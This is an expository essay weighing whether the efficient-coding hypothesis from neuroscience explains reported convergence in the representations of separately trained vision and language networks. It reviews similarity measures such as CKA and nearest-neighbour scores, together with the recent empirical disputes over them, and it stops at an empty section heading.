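# Does efficient coding predict that separately trained neural networks learn similar representations?

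## The efficient-coding argument for shared representations

Efficient coding is the hypothesis from neuroscience that a sensory system, such as the eye and the nerves behind it, carries as much information about its input as its physical limits allow and uses little capacity on what is already predictable. The psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed it for people and animals in the 1950s and early 1960s, and it has since entered a discussion about machines.

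An artificial neural network represents each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a long list of numbers, which are the activity of its internal units. Researchers report that separately trained networks often have similar representations, meaning that inputs that lie close together in one network tend to lie close together in another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even in different modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the objects outside only by their shadows; in this analogy, pictures and captions are the shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode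 Reality* (2026) that language and vision models align because they are "both shadows of the same world".

The similarity between separately trained networks' representations depends on how it is measured, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues. If the similarity is real, efficient coding seems to explain it. On this account, there is a best way to encode the world, and every good enough network finds it.

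### Predictable signals and limited channels

Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, started from the observation that the visual world is predictable. Anyone who knows what some of the eye's receptors are doing can guess, better than chance, what the others are doing and what all of them will do next. To measure this predictability, Attneave divided a simple picture, a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall, into 50 rows of 80 cells. Six people then guessed the colour of each cell in order, trying again after every mistake. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 mistakes, but they made between 13 and 26. From this Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits of information, against a maximum of 6,340 for that many cells in three colours, which makes it between 97.5 and 99.5 per cent redundant.

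The mistakes fell mostly at edges, especially where an edge changes direction. Attneave drew a recognisable sleeping cat by connecting 38 points of sharp curvature. He also argued that a brain could not keep a separate response to every possible pattern on the retina. The human retina has at least four million cones, so even if each were only on or off, there would be 2 to the power of four million possible patterns. Attneave concluded that a major function of perception is to remove some of the redundancy and describe the input more compactly.

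Barlow (1961) reached the same idea by studying nerve cells. *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* proposes three possible functions for a sensory relay, a junction where one set of nerve fibres passes its messages to the next. A relay might detect a few "passwords", such as the small moving object that makes a frog snap. It might be a filter that other parts of the nervous system can adjust. Or it might recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing comparatively little information. Barlow gave most space to the third proposal, now called efficient coding.

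A password detector discards most of its input, whereas a redundancy-reducing relay keeps the information and encodes it more compactly. A newspaper can similarly leave out that the sun set last night without misleading its readers. Forty years later, Barlow (2001) conceded in *Redundancy reduction revisited* that the original hypothesis had overemphasized compression, but he maintained that redundancy is important.

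### Entropy, mutual information and redundancy

Barlow stated the hypothesis in the terms of information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon had set out in 1948. If a message m arrives with probability P(m), its information is −log₂ P(m) bits, so a rare message carries more than a common one. The average over all messages is the entropy:

H = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between two variables A and B is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, or I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), where H(A,B) is the entropy of the pair. A channel's capacity C is the greatest rate at which it can carry information. If messages of average duration T have entropy H, their redundancy is 1 − H/(CT), the fraction of the channel's capacity that they leave unused.

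Suppose two units, A and B, are each on half the time and agree nine times out of ten. Each has an entropy of one bit, so together they could carry two bits, but their joint entropy is only 1.47 bits. The 0.53-bit difference is the mutual information between A and B, and the redundancy is 1 − 1.47/2, or about 27 per cent.

If we replace B with a unit D that is on only when A and B differ, no information is lost, because A and D together determine B. A and D are also independent, since D is on a tenth of the time whether A is on or off. But they still carry only 1.47 bits, and two units could carry two. All the unused capacity is now in D, which is nearly always off. Giving D a smaller channel of 0.47 bits, just enough for a unit that is on a tenth of the time, removes this waste. Redundancy therefore depends on the assumed channel limits as well as on the code. Barlow assumed noiseless fibres,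 all-or-nothing impulses and a limited average number of impulses, and acknowledged that these assumptions were too simple for real nerves.

Being uncorrelated is a weaker condition than being independent. Suppose a unit U takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a unit V is the square of U. Their correlation is zero, because V is just as high when U is −1 as when U is 1. But U determines V completely, and their mutual information is 0.92 bits. Correlation measures only linear dependence, so whitening, which transforms a code so that its units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, can leave much redundancy. A factorial code has no redundancy between its units, because they are statistically independent.

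Barlow counted the codes that the principle allows in the smallest interesting case, a relay with two input fibres and two output fibres. There are four possible inputs and four possible outputs, so 24 codes pair them off without losing information. A code uses the fewest impulses if the most common input produces none and the rarest produces one in each output fibre. Two of the 24 codes do this, and they differ only in which output fibre is which. Barlow remarked that either would do unless impulses in the two fibres have different values.

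Efficiency no longer determines the code when there are three fibres in and three out. There are then 40,320 lossless codes. If no two inputs are equally common, the same rule leaves 36, because the three inputs after the most common one can take the single-impulse outputs in any order, and the next three can take the double-impulse outputs in any order. Renaming the output fibres accounts for a factor of six. That leaves six different lossless codes that use the same number of impulses on average, and no renaming turns one into another. Barlow did not claim that efficiency alone would determine the code. Faced with the enormous number of possible codes for larger inputs, Barlow supposed that genetic factors and pure chance would restrict the choice, and asked only that a considerable range be left for experience to select from.

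### The argument in four premises

The argument links efficient codes to shared codes through the statistics of the input. In *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*, Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2007) explain that the idea is attractive because an efficient code matches the distribution of its inputs, so what a brain computes, perhaps down to single neurons, should be predictable from the statistics of the sensory world. If that is right, the same prediction applies to any two systems that face the same statistics. The argument has four premises.

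1. The systems observe one world.
2. Each system's code preserves the information in its input and reduces redundancy.
3. The best code of this kind is unique, up to changes that make no difference.
4. Training finds it.

The systems' codes therefore match, up to those same harmless changes. The reasoning is valid, so the strength of the argument depends on whether the premises are true and on what "harmless" means.

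The first premise is weaker than it looks, because an efficient code is a code for an input, and two systems can observe the same world through very different inputs. Two vision networks trained on similar photographs receive inputs with roughly the same statistics, but a vision network and a language network do not. A photograph of a desk shows the grain of the wood, while a caption contains a particular choice of words, and a code that preserves everything in its input will preserve these details too. Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley who thinks the Platonic hypothesis is wrong, made a related complaint to Quanta Magazine. He said that the pictures and captions in Huh's test contained very similar information by design, and that most data do not translate so well. Applying the argument across modalities therefore requires assuming either that the inputs contain the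 same information or that the codes preserve only the information they share. Huh and colleagues make the first, stronger assumption in their mathematical argument, where every observation corresponds one-to-one to an event in the world, and they acknowledge that real observations violate it.

The second premise requires a code both to preserve information about the input and to avoid redundancy between its units. Neither requirement does much to narrow the options alone. Any reversible scrambling of the input preserves information, and units that flip coins and ignore the input have no redundancy between them. The two requirements together do narrow the options, and the third premise is that they leave only one code. Work by Bialek and colleagues gives a small reason to doubt this. In their recordings from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly's visual system, many aspects of the response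 varied from fly to fly while the efficiency of the coding stayed nearly constant. This evidence comes from single neurons in flies rather than populations of units in artificial networks, but it shows that codes can differ in practice even when they are about equally efficient.

The networks in these comparisons were mostly trained to predict the next word, name the object in a picture, fill in a masked patch, or match a picture to its caption, not to reduce redundancy. The fourth premise therefore holds only if this training produces an efficient code as a by-product and gets close enough to the optimum for the optimum to matter.

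### What counts as a match

Two networks never have the same numbers in the same places, so "match" needs a definition. Run n inputs through a network and write the representations as the rows of a table X, one column per unit. Let Y be the table for a second network. From strict to loose, people usually have one of these relations in mind:

- *The same units, up to order and sign.* Each unit of one network has a twin in the other, possibly in a different position and possibly with plus and minus swapped.
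- *The same up to a rotation.* Y = XQ, where Q rotates or reflects the whole cloud of points and keeps its shape. Single units need not correspond.
- *The same up to an invertible linear map.* Y = XA, where A may also stretch and shear the cloud, as long as the step can be undone.
- *The same neighbours.* Each input has the same inputs nearest to it in both networks, and nothing else need agree.

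These differ in whether they preserve the kernel, the table of inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs, K = XXᵀ. The kernel shows how similar the network makes any two inputs. Because it has one row and one column per input, it can be compared between networks with different numbers of units. Huh and colleagues define alignment as similarity between kernels. Reordering units, flipping their signs and rotating the representation all leave the kernel unchanged, because each multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, and QQᵀ = I. A general invertible linear map changes the kernel, and so can a change that preserves only which inputs are neighbours.

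The kinds of similarity on the list are also not strictly ordered by strength, because a linear map can change which inputs are neighbours, while a nonlinear map can preserve neighbours even when no linear map relates the two codes.

Allowing any invertible linear map has a further drawback, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved. If a score ignores all such maps, it gives the same result for every representation that has at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the inputs' representations are linearly independent. With that much room a linear map can turn any such set of points into any other, so a "match" means nothing. They recommended a score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling and nothing more: centered kernel alignment, or CKA. To compute it, subtract each unit's average, form the two kernels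 K and L, and take

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum over all pairs of inputs i and j. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, read as two long lists of numbers. It is 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues used for their main results, covers much less. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in the first network, N₁(i), and in the second, N₂(i). Count the overlap, divide by k and average over the n inputs:

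m = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis compares a vision network with a language network by giving one 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and the other their captions. The score is the average fraction of each input's k = 10 nearest neighbours that the two networks share, so unrelated representations would score about 0.01 by chance. An earlier comparison using CKA showed only a very weak trend. The paper defends the looser score by arguing that CKA also counts how similar a network makes unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that this may not be worth getting right.

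A small example shows how far these standards can diverge. Suppose one network places four equally common inputs at the corners of a rectangle, (±1, ±2), and a second network places them at (±4, ±2), which is the first rectangle stretched fourfold along one axis.

| Second code compared with the first | Kernel | CKA | Neighbour score (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units reordered or signs flipped | unchanged | 1 | 1 |
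| Rotated | unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched fourfold along one axis | changed | 0.47 | 0 |

The stretch loses no information, and one multiplication undoes it. But every input's nearest neighbour has changed.

In both arrangements the two units are independent, each takes its two values equally often, and together they carry two bits. If each unit's capacity is one bit, the most that two values allow, neither code has any redundancy. Lossless coding without redundancy therefore does not determine the kernel on its own, even in this case. A further constraint must set the scale of the units, as whitening does by giving them equal variance. The six three-fibre codes that remain under Barlow's rule also have six different kernels, but those differences are not due to scale.

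The "harmless" changes in the third premise must therefore leave the kernel unchanged or multiply it by a constant. Two networks that find the best code will score 1 on both measures if that code is unique up to a rotation, but they can score poorly if it is unique only up to an invertible linear map.

### Who relies on efficient coding

Huh and colleagues do not make the efficient-coding argument themselves, though it is meant to support their hypothesis. They cite Barlow once, when discussing why networks resemble brains, and remark that both face the problem of efficiently extracting the structure in images, text and sounds. They give three other explanations for convergence among networks. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few; larger networks are more likely to reach a shared optimum, if one exists; and networks are biased towards simple solutions. The bias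 towards simplicity is the closest of these to efficient coding, but a simple function need not reduce redundancy. A network that copied its input would compute a very simple function, and its code would be as redundant as the input.

Other papers rely more heavily on efficiency or compression. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, attribute the resemblance between brains and deep networks to a shared pressure to compress in ways that keep working when the environment shifts. They regard efficient coding as incomplete without these shifts, since compression can also produce "compact fictions". *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) uses efficient coding to train a network layer by layer without labels, and compares the result with the visual cortex after training on only 1,000 images. Urbach and Schneidman (2025), in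 *Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks*, also start from redundancy reduction, but they train each network towards the others' representations, so agreement among them isn't evidence about separately trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) attributes shared representations to structure in the data, which is close to the first premise of the efficient-coding argument, but it doesn't use the other three.

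In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) criticise claims of universal representation, but they also give the clearest statement that these claims rely on normative theories of neural coding, such as efficient coding. On these theories, systems with the same goal find similar solutions. Their example is the edge detector, which appears in humans, mice and computer models and is optimal for breaking down natural images with limited energy. They accept the example but reject the generalisation because it assumes that all systems share a single optimum. They argue that systems come to resemble each other only as far as their senses, goals and resources overlap, so a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not have human representations.

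## How similar separately trained networks have been found to be

Real networks don't match perfectly on either CKA or the mutual nearest-neighbour score, and the size of the gap depends on which networks, inputs and scores the researchers choose. Most of the dispute is about how similar vision networks are to language models, and much of the research on this uses the same 1,024 pictures and captions. Isola told Quanta Magazine that half of the research community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

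### The first measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks with different architectures, training data and objectives. They grouped the networks by how well they performed on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a standard collection of tasks. Within each group, they measured how much the networks agreed on which photographs of places were nearest neighbours. The best-performing networks agreed most.

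They then compared vision networks with language models on the Wikipedia pictures and captions. The neighbour score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted ordinary web text. Better vision networks also matched language models more closely. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures to captions, scored higher than networks trained only on pictures, but further training to sort pictures into categories reduced this advantage.

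The scores were small. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled pictures, and the language model OpenLLaMA, and got 0.135. This means the two networks shared an average of 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. An explanation for this low but far above-chance agreement may not explain why more capable models tend to agree more.

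Huh and colleagues also cite older experiments that join, or "stitch", the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Each layer, or stage of a network's computation, has its own representation of the input. If the joined network works with only a simple trained connection between the two parts, their representations are compatible. Stitching has worked between networks trained on different sets of photographs. A single linear map from a vision network's representations into a language model also enabled the language model to describe pictures. But a linear map can change the kernel, so these results don't establish that the kernels match.

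### How width and depth inflate the scores

Some of the measured similarity is a measurement artifact. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two such artifacts grow with network size, so they can be mistaken for convergence.

One comes from width, the number of units. Suppose that two "networks" ignore their inputs and give each of n inputs d random numbers. In each kernel, the diagonal entries, which compare an input with itself, are about d. The other entries are only about √d in size, because long lists of random numbers are nearly perpendicular to each other. Both kernels are therefore a strong diagonal on a weak background, and CKA registers a match. For independent Gaussian noise of equal width, its expected value is about

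CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.2 for 256 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units, even though the two representations are unrelated. Real representations vary mainly along fewer directions than they have units, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width. In the vision–language comparison, the ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. The neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

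The other accident comes from depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the best score. A 24-layer vision network and a 32-layer language model have 768 pairs. The best of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one, and a deeper language model adds more pairs. If chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected best of M scores can exceed μ by an amount of order σ√(log M). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of tries, but the effect still grows with depth.

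Gröger and colleagues correct both effects at once by shuffling. They keep the pictures in place, deal the captions out at random, and compute the best score over all layer pairs exactly as before, using the same shuffle in every layer. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. Many repetitions give a threshold c that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time, and the calibrated score is

s_cal = (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

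In a made-up example, a small model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 has an adjusted score of 0.20, while a large model with a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65 has an adjusted score of only 0.14. The raw score rises with model size, but the adjusted score falls.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each matching one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision networks. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two representations remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that compares only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Tests with video networks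 instead of image networks gave the same pattern, though the neighbour trend was clear only for the two larger video networks.

The paper concludes that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships rather than on a whole kernel, which it calls the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This claim is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since networks with the same kernel must also have the same neighbours. It is also mainly about the trend as models improve. Calibrated CKA can stay well above zero without rising.

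Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that even the loss of the trend may be partly an artefact of the correction. The threshold comes from the layers that match best by chance, which may not be the layers that match best when the captions are in the right order. It rises with the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a representation varies substantially, so the correction can reduce larger models' scores more. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum similarity across layers changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop that Shi and colleagues could predict from features of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that convergence of the whole kernel remains an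 open question, which seems right. The shuffling test is sound for checking whether a given similarity exceeds chance, but it is less suited to ranking models whose thresholds differ.

### Shared links and shared distances

The neighbour score differs from CKA in being local and in ignoring exact distances. Either difference could explain Gröger and colleagues' result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two explanations using the same 204 pairs.

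To cover the whole sample without comparing distances directly, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length, where a link's length is the distance between the two inputs it joins. For n inputs the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that two representations' trees share. After calibration, the results were much like those for the neighbour score. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance, agreement generally rose with model size, and the two scores ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968).

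You and colleagues then added distances to both measures. They gave each shared link a weight that shrinks when its length differs between the networks:

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks, each rescaled to its network's typical distances. A smaller t makes the test stricter. If the two lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link keeps 91 per cent of its weight at t = 1 but less than 0.01 per cent at t = 0.01.

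| Strictness | Neighbour agreement retained | Tree agreement retained |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Agreement falls at nearly the same rate on the local and global measures, and the trend with model size flattens on both. You et al. conclude that it matters whether a score uses distances, not whether it is local.

The last row is weaker evidence against similarity than it appears. A simple model in which link lengths differ by about a fifth on average, with small differences more common than large ones, reproduces all six figures to within a few percentage points. So distances in vision and language networks seem to match loosely, at least for the links they share, but they do not match closely enough for the networks to have the same kernel.

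The spanning tree is also less global than it looks. The shortest link from any input is always in the tree, because otherwise swapping it in for a longer link would reduce the tree's total length. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language networks share, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining shared links are more numerous than chance would predict, but no trend with size has been established. This objection doesn't undermine the finding about distances by You and colleagues, but their case for convergence at the global scale is much weaker.

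### Larger samples and finer neighbourhoods

In a sample of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent. In a sample this small, they may not be very similar to the input, and two networks may share neighbours only because the sample contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the sample to a million items and then to 15 million, without increasing k. With k = 10, the agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and with k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still thousands of times the chance level, but they mean that the two networks shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

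One example is a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both networks may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision network finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, both of which are reasonable choices.

A large collection alone doesn't make neighbour scores collapse. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes kept a score of about 0.6 for the single nearest neighbour as the collection grew to a million, and two DINOv2 networks stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The networks in each pair share a training recipe, which raises their score. But the score for DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't share one, also fell far less than the score for any pair of a vision network and a language model. Over the same range, same-modality scores fell by at most half, whereas the vision–language score for k = 1 fell about fiftyfold.

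Koepke and colleagues found that vision–language agreement stayed stable when they let k grow with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent of items. They argue from this that the "local" agreement that survives Gröger and colleagues' calibration is not really local. In a collection of a million items, the nearest 1 per cent is 10,000 items, which is closer to a broad category than to a neighbourhood. In their view, the neighbour score that survived calibration and the CKA trend that vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap, in which the networks share broad groups such as cars, dogs and churches but arrange the members of each group differently.

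Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed k measures something different in each collection. As items become denser, the tenth-nearest neighbour moves closer, so the test compares the networks over shorter distances. The fall in the score is then at least partly an effect of scale. They also confirm that the score is nearly stable when k stays a fixed fraction of the sample. The two groups disagree less than they first appear to, because Koepke and colleagues also describe the larger test as a finer one. Both accounts imply that a neighbour score means very little unless the sample size is reported with it.

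Shi and colleagues also conjecture how the score behaves at fixed k as the sample grows without limit. It should approach 1 if the two representations agree up to a local change of scale, settle between 0 and 1 if one is some other smooth transformation of the other, and go to 0 if one network separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. If this conjecture is correct, the score for pictures and captions should fall towards zero. Two photographs with nearly the same caption can look quite different, and a vision network that preserves the difference will separate them, even if both it and the language model encode their inputs well. In the efficient-coding argument, such details are nuisance because they appear in only one modality's observation.

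Koepke and colleagues tested whether missing information is the whole explanation. They used Google's model Gemini to write new captions of about 500 words. These raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew. On photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, longer captions stopped helping after 100 to 250 words, when vision–language agreement was still well below agreement between two vision networks. Terse captions therefore explain only part of the gap. But even 500 words leave out most of what a photograph contains, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of differently organised representations from the effect of different inputs.

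The size of the gap on ImageNet also depends strongly on the score used. Besides CKA, Koepke and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. Vision networks scored about 0.95 with others from the same family and about 0.82 with those from different families. Vision–language pairs reached 83 to 92 per cent of the vision networks' level on CKA, which mostly reflects a few strong directions of variation, but only 51 to 58 per cent on RSA.

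The paper presents this as further evidence that the modalities share a coarse layout and differ in the detail, but some of its figures fit that summary poorly. Within single categories, where only detail is left, vision–language pairs reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision networks' level. For category averages they scored 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision networks. By this measure, vision–language pairs fall short by about as much on the coarse layout as on the detail. The collapse in neighbour scores is better evidence of disagreement in the detail than the RSA results are.

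All these tests pair each picture with exactly one caption, although a picture can have many captions and a caption can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tried a collection with 11 generated captions for each photograph, and another with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt. Adding more pictures per prompt lowered the neighbour score, because a picture's closest neighbours were now other pictures of the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbour was still another prompt. Adding captions had a similar effect, even when k covered 1 per cent of the items and any caption of the right picture counted as a match. A modified score that adapts k to the local density and groups the duplicates stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a defect of the score, not as evidence that the representations differ. Even so, the usual scores depend on an artificial one-to-one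 pairing.

### Whether abler language models match vision better

The original trend came from models available by early 2024. Koepke and colleagues extended it to 55 language models and found that newer ones do not follow it. They fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict newer models' neighbour scores from their results on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. On every test, the predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average. The result was the same with all four sizes of DINOv2, so it was not caused by using a small vision network. On measures closer to plain text prediction, which Huh and colleagues had used, the line partly extended to newer models. The trend also vanished among a million items with k = 10, but returned when k was raised to 1 per cent of the items.

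Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of the weakness to the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and measured the language models' ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation between ability and agreement was 0.46 on the noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a collection with long, careful captions written by people. Calibration did not change the DOCCI correlation. It was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the captions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions matter more than long ones. Measuring ability with a science test gave a correlation of 0.73, but a test of mathematical word problems gave no significant correlation.

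Herbst and colleagues' result supports a limited version of the trend, in which language models that know more about the world tend to match vision networks better if the captions describe the pictures well. But all of these measurements compared each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so they only measure the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. Nobody has shown that more capable language models also match vision networks better in fine detail. There are also ways to increase agreement other than making models larger. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, report that networks trained to predict one view's representation from another's reach higher alignment than 70-billion-parameter language models.

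### Networks trained on the same kind of data

The evidence for similarity is much stronger within a modality than between pictures and text. Herbst and colleagues measured same-modality and vision–language pairs on the same Wikipedia items with the same score. The vision network DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3 reached 0.143 at their best pair of layers, while two vision networks reached 0.538 and two language models about 0.5. With better captions, the vision–language score rose above 0.3. That was still well below the same-modality scores, but higher than the agreement between the picture and text halves of CLIP, which are explicitly trained to match.

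Agreement on neighbours does not show what transformation relates two representations. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, tested this directly on image classifiers. They trained networks of the same architecture from different random starting points and mapped one network's representation onto the other's in three ways: with any linear map, with a rotation, and by pairing up individual units. The linear map did best, as it must, but the rotation did nearly as well, so allowing stretching and shearing added little. The efficient-coding argument needs this kind of close match under rotation.

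Matching individual units between the networks gave lower scores, but they were still well above chance, and they almost always dropped when the researchers first rotated one network's representation at random. So the networks share some individual units as well as the overall shape of the representation. A theory that determines the code only up to a rotation does not explain the shared units.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that nearly all of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before the networks' accuracy levelled off. They infer that most of it comes from input statistics and architecture rather than from the finished solution to the task. Learning still matters, since untrained networks agreed much less, especially in their deeper layers. The agreement is also partly specific to the kind of data the networks learned from. On pictures unlike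 those in training, the early layers of different networks stayed closely matched, but the deeper layers diverged, and did so more as the pictures became stranger.

Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated the representations of many networks into one common space. They tested 21 image classifiers on 5,000 pictures that they had not used to find the rotations. Between 64 and 87 per cent of the time, a picture's representation in one network was closest to the same picture's representation in another network, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance. The average correlation between the networks' coordinates was only 0.35 to 0.53, so a partial match is enough to recognise a picture among thousands. For language models, the average correlation was 0.48 to 0.58. The networks agreed most on typical, uncluttered examples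 of a category and least on ambiguous ones.

There is also evidence that whole kernels are similar across language models. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how internal activity affects a model's output, instead of comparing the activity itself. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction of internal change that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared the kernels of these directions between models from different families, using a form of CKA that corrects for chance. The score reached 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words and 0.76 for the ordinary activity. It rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

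A rotation was again nearly as good as an unconstrained linear map. Murphy and Brostow rotated directions from one language model into another and used them to push the second model towards chosen words. The rotated directions had 92 per cent of the effect of those carried over by the best linear map. More surprisingly, a rotation also worked between a language model and image classifiers never trained on text. Murphy and Brostow fitted it using the names of some of the classifiers' categories, then used it to carry over the direction for a category left out of the fitting. Pushing the classifier in that direction raised that category's score above almost all others. This is causal evidence that vision and language models share structure, and a rotation is a stricter relation than shared neighbours. But the evidence is at the level of whole categories, so it fits Koepke and colleagues' picture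 of coarse agreement.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, claim more. They argue that networks share the directions between inputs even where they do not share the inputs' positions, much as two maps with different origins can agree on the way from the station to the museum. With aᵢ and bᵢ for input i's representation in two networks, they measured the cosine of the angle between aᵢ − aⱼ and bᵢ − bⱼ, after fitting one rotation on separate data. Across 44 networks, it was near zero for untrained pairs and substantial for trained ones:

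| What the directions connect | Vision–vision | Language–language | Vision–language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pictures or captions | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Averages for whole concepts | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

Shang and colleagues reduced each representation to its main directions and whitened it before rotating, which weakens this interpretation. If one representation is an invertible linear map of another, whitening both leaves only a rotation between them. A high score is therefore evidence that the representations match up to a linear map, but the original kernels may still differ.

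The position scores were lower than the direction scores (0.19 for single vision–language pairs) partly because they included each network's average representation, which cancels when one input is subtracted from another. Once the averages are removed, positions and directions carry nearly the same information, because for two inputs picked at random the mean of (aᵢ − aⱼ)·(bᵢ − bⱼ) is twice the mean of aᵢ·bᵢ. The scores still give a useful ranking, with vision–language agreement below both kinds of same-modality agreement, and agreement about concepts above agreement about single items. The authors did not compute CKA or neighbour scores, and they leave open whether the shared geometry is the only one a capable network could have.

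### The similarity to be explained

The evidence supports different claims for the two kinds of pair, and at different grades of similarity:

| Relation between the representations | Same modality | Vision and language |
|---|---|---|
| Same units, up to order | Partial, in image classifiers with the same architecture (Kapoor and colleagues) | Not established |
| Same up to a rotation | Approximate. A rotation does nearly as well as any linear map, and chance-corrected CKA reaches 0.78 between language models (Murphy and Brostow) | Partial, and clearest for whole categories |
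| Same up to an invertible linear map | Direction scores of 0.45 for vision and 0.73 for language (Shang and colleagues) | Direction score of 0.31 |
| Same ten neighbours among 1,024 items | About 0.5 (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.14 with noisy captions, about 0.3 with good ones |
| Same nearest neighbours in much larger collections | At most a halving of the score (Koepke and colleagues) | Close to zero |

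An explanation has to account for why networks trained on the same modality have roughly similar but not identical kernels, and why their individual units agree to some extent. It should also allow for most of this agreement appearing early in training and weakening on unfamiliar inputs. Between vision and language networks, it has to account for shared categories, loose agreement on distances and very little agreement on fine detail. More capable language models match vision networks better at the coarse scale when the captions are good, but it is unsettled whether the whole kernels converge as models get larger. An explanation that predicts identical kernels across modalities predicts more similarity than anyone has measured.

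## What decorrelation and independence fix in a linear system

The efficient-coding argument works best for linear codes, in which each unit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. Whitening a linear code determines its kernel, so two systems that whiten the same input assign the same similarity to any two inputs. If the input has suitable statistics, making the units independent also determines the individual units.

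### Why all whitened codes have the same kernel

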